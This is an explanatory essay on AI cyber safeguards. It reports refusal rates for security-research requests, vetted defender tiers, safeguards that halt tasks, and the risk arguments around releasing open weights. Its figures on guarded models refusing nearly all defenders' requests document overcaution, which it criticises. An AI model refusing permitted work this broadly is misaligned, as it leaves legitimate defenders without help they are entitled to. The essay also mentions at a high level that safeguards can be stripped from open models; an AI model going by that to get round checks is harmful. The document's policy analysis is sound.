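The easiest way to strengthen a safeguards argument is to refuse more requests, but much of the burden falls on honest users. In August 2026 OpenAI compared its models on requests of the kind that security researchers make. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of them, while the standard, guarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent. With Daybreak Blue, a tier for vetted defenders, the rate was about 2 per cent, according to it-daily, so those defenders were hardly better off on this test than the public. The requests were presumably advanced, so most everyday defensive work should fare better.

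Broad refusals are inefficient because attackers make up a small share of the people who ask such questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 defenders and 10 attackers ask for help with an exploit, and the model refuses 98.5 per cent of each group. It turns away about 985 defenders to stop about 10 attackers. That may still be worthwhile if one of those attackers could shut down a hospital, but a developer that reports only its success against jailbreaks leaves out the defenders, who are most of the people affected.

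Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may pause or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but if a program calls the model directly, the task will stop. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers complain that the Blue tier's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the refusals removed. They have a point, though defenders can run the same open models, as Hugging Face did in July. But the limits deprive defenders of the closed models' lead over open ones, which AISI estimates at 4 to 7 months. They could have used that time to repair their systems.

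Vetted access is meant to give some of that time back. The Firefox fixes show that it can work, and Google's Fairwind programme and Anthropic's Glasswing serve a similar purpose. The early users of GPT-6 Cyber include Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which already have strong security teams. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with little money. It will help a small water company only if the company has somebody who can use the model and install the fixes.

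### Why open weights are the hard case

Publishing a model's weights removes nearly everything that a safeguards argument relies on. Google says that a release may let people strip out any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. The developer also can't control who uses the model or monitor what they do with it on their own machines. If later testing reveals a dangerous ability, the developer can stop distributing the weights, but people will still have the copies they downloaded.

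That leaves the developer with two arguments, inability and marginal risk. Either one has to hold for as long as people might use the model, including with software and training methods that don't exist yet. OpenAI says capability tests should include training the model further if its weights will be public, because attackers will be able to train it further too.

It is already doubtful that the best open models are incapable of cyber misuse. In July 2026, the two that AISI assessed were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, which puts them roughly level with those of December 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in that period and treated it as having High cyber capability. The comparison is approximate, because AISI measured performance on its own tasks and did not apply OpenAI's threshold. Still, a developer that published a model of similar strength today would be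 claiming that it was incapable of cyber misuse, which OpenAI was not prepared to claim about GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

Google also allows release when the benefits outweigh the risks. Open models benefit defenders, who can run them privately and without refusals. These benefits are a reason to accept a risk, but the developer would still have to say how large the risk is.

The marginal risk argument works well for an open model that is no better than those already public, since attackers gain nothing from it. The argument fails for the first open model to reach a new level of capability, because no earlier open model is comparable. For example, the developer of the first open model with Astra's abilities could not cite Astra as proof that attackers already have such a tool, because OpenAI still controls who can use Astra and for what.
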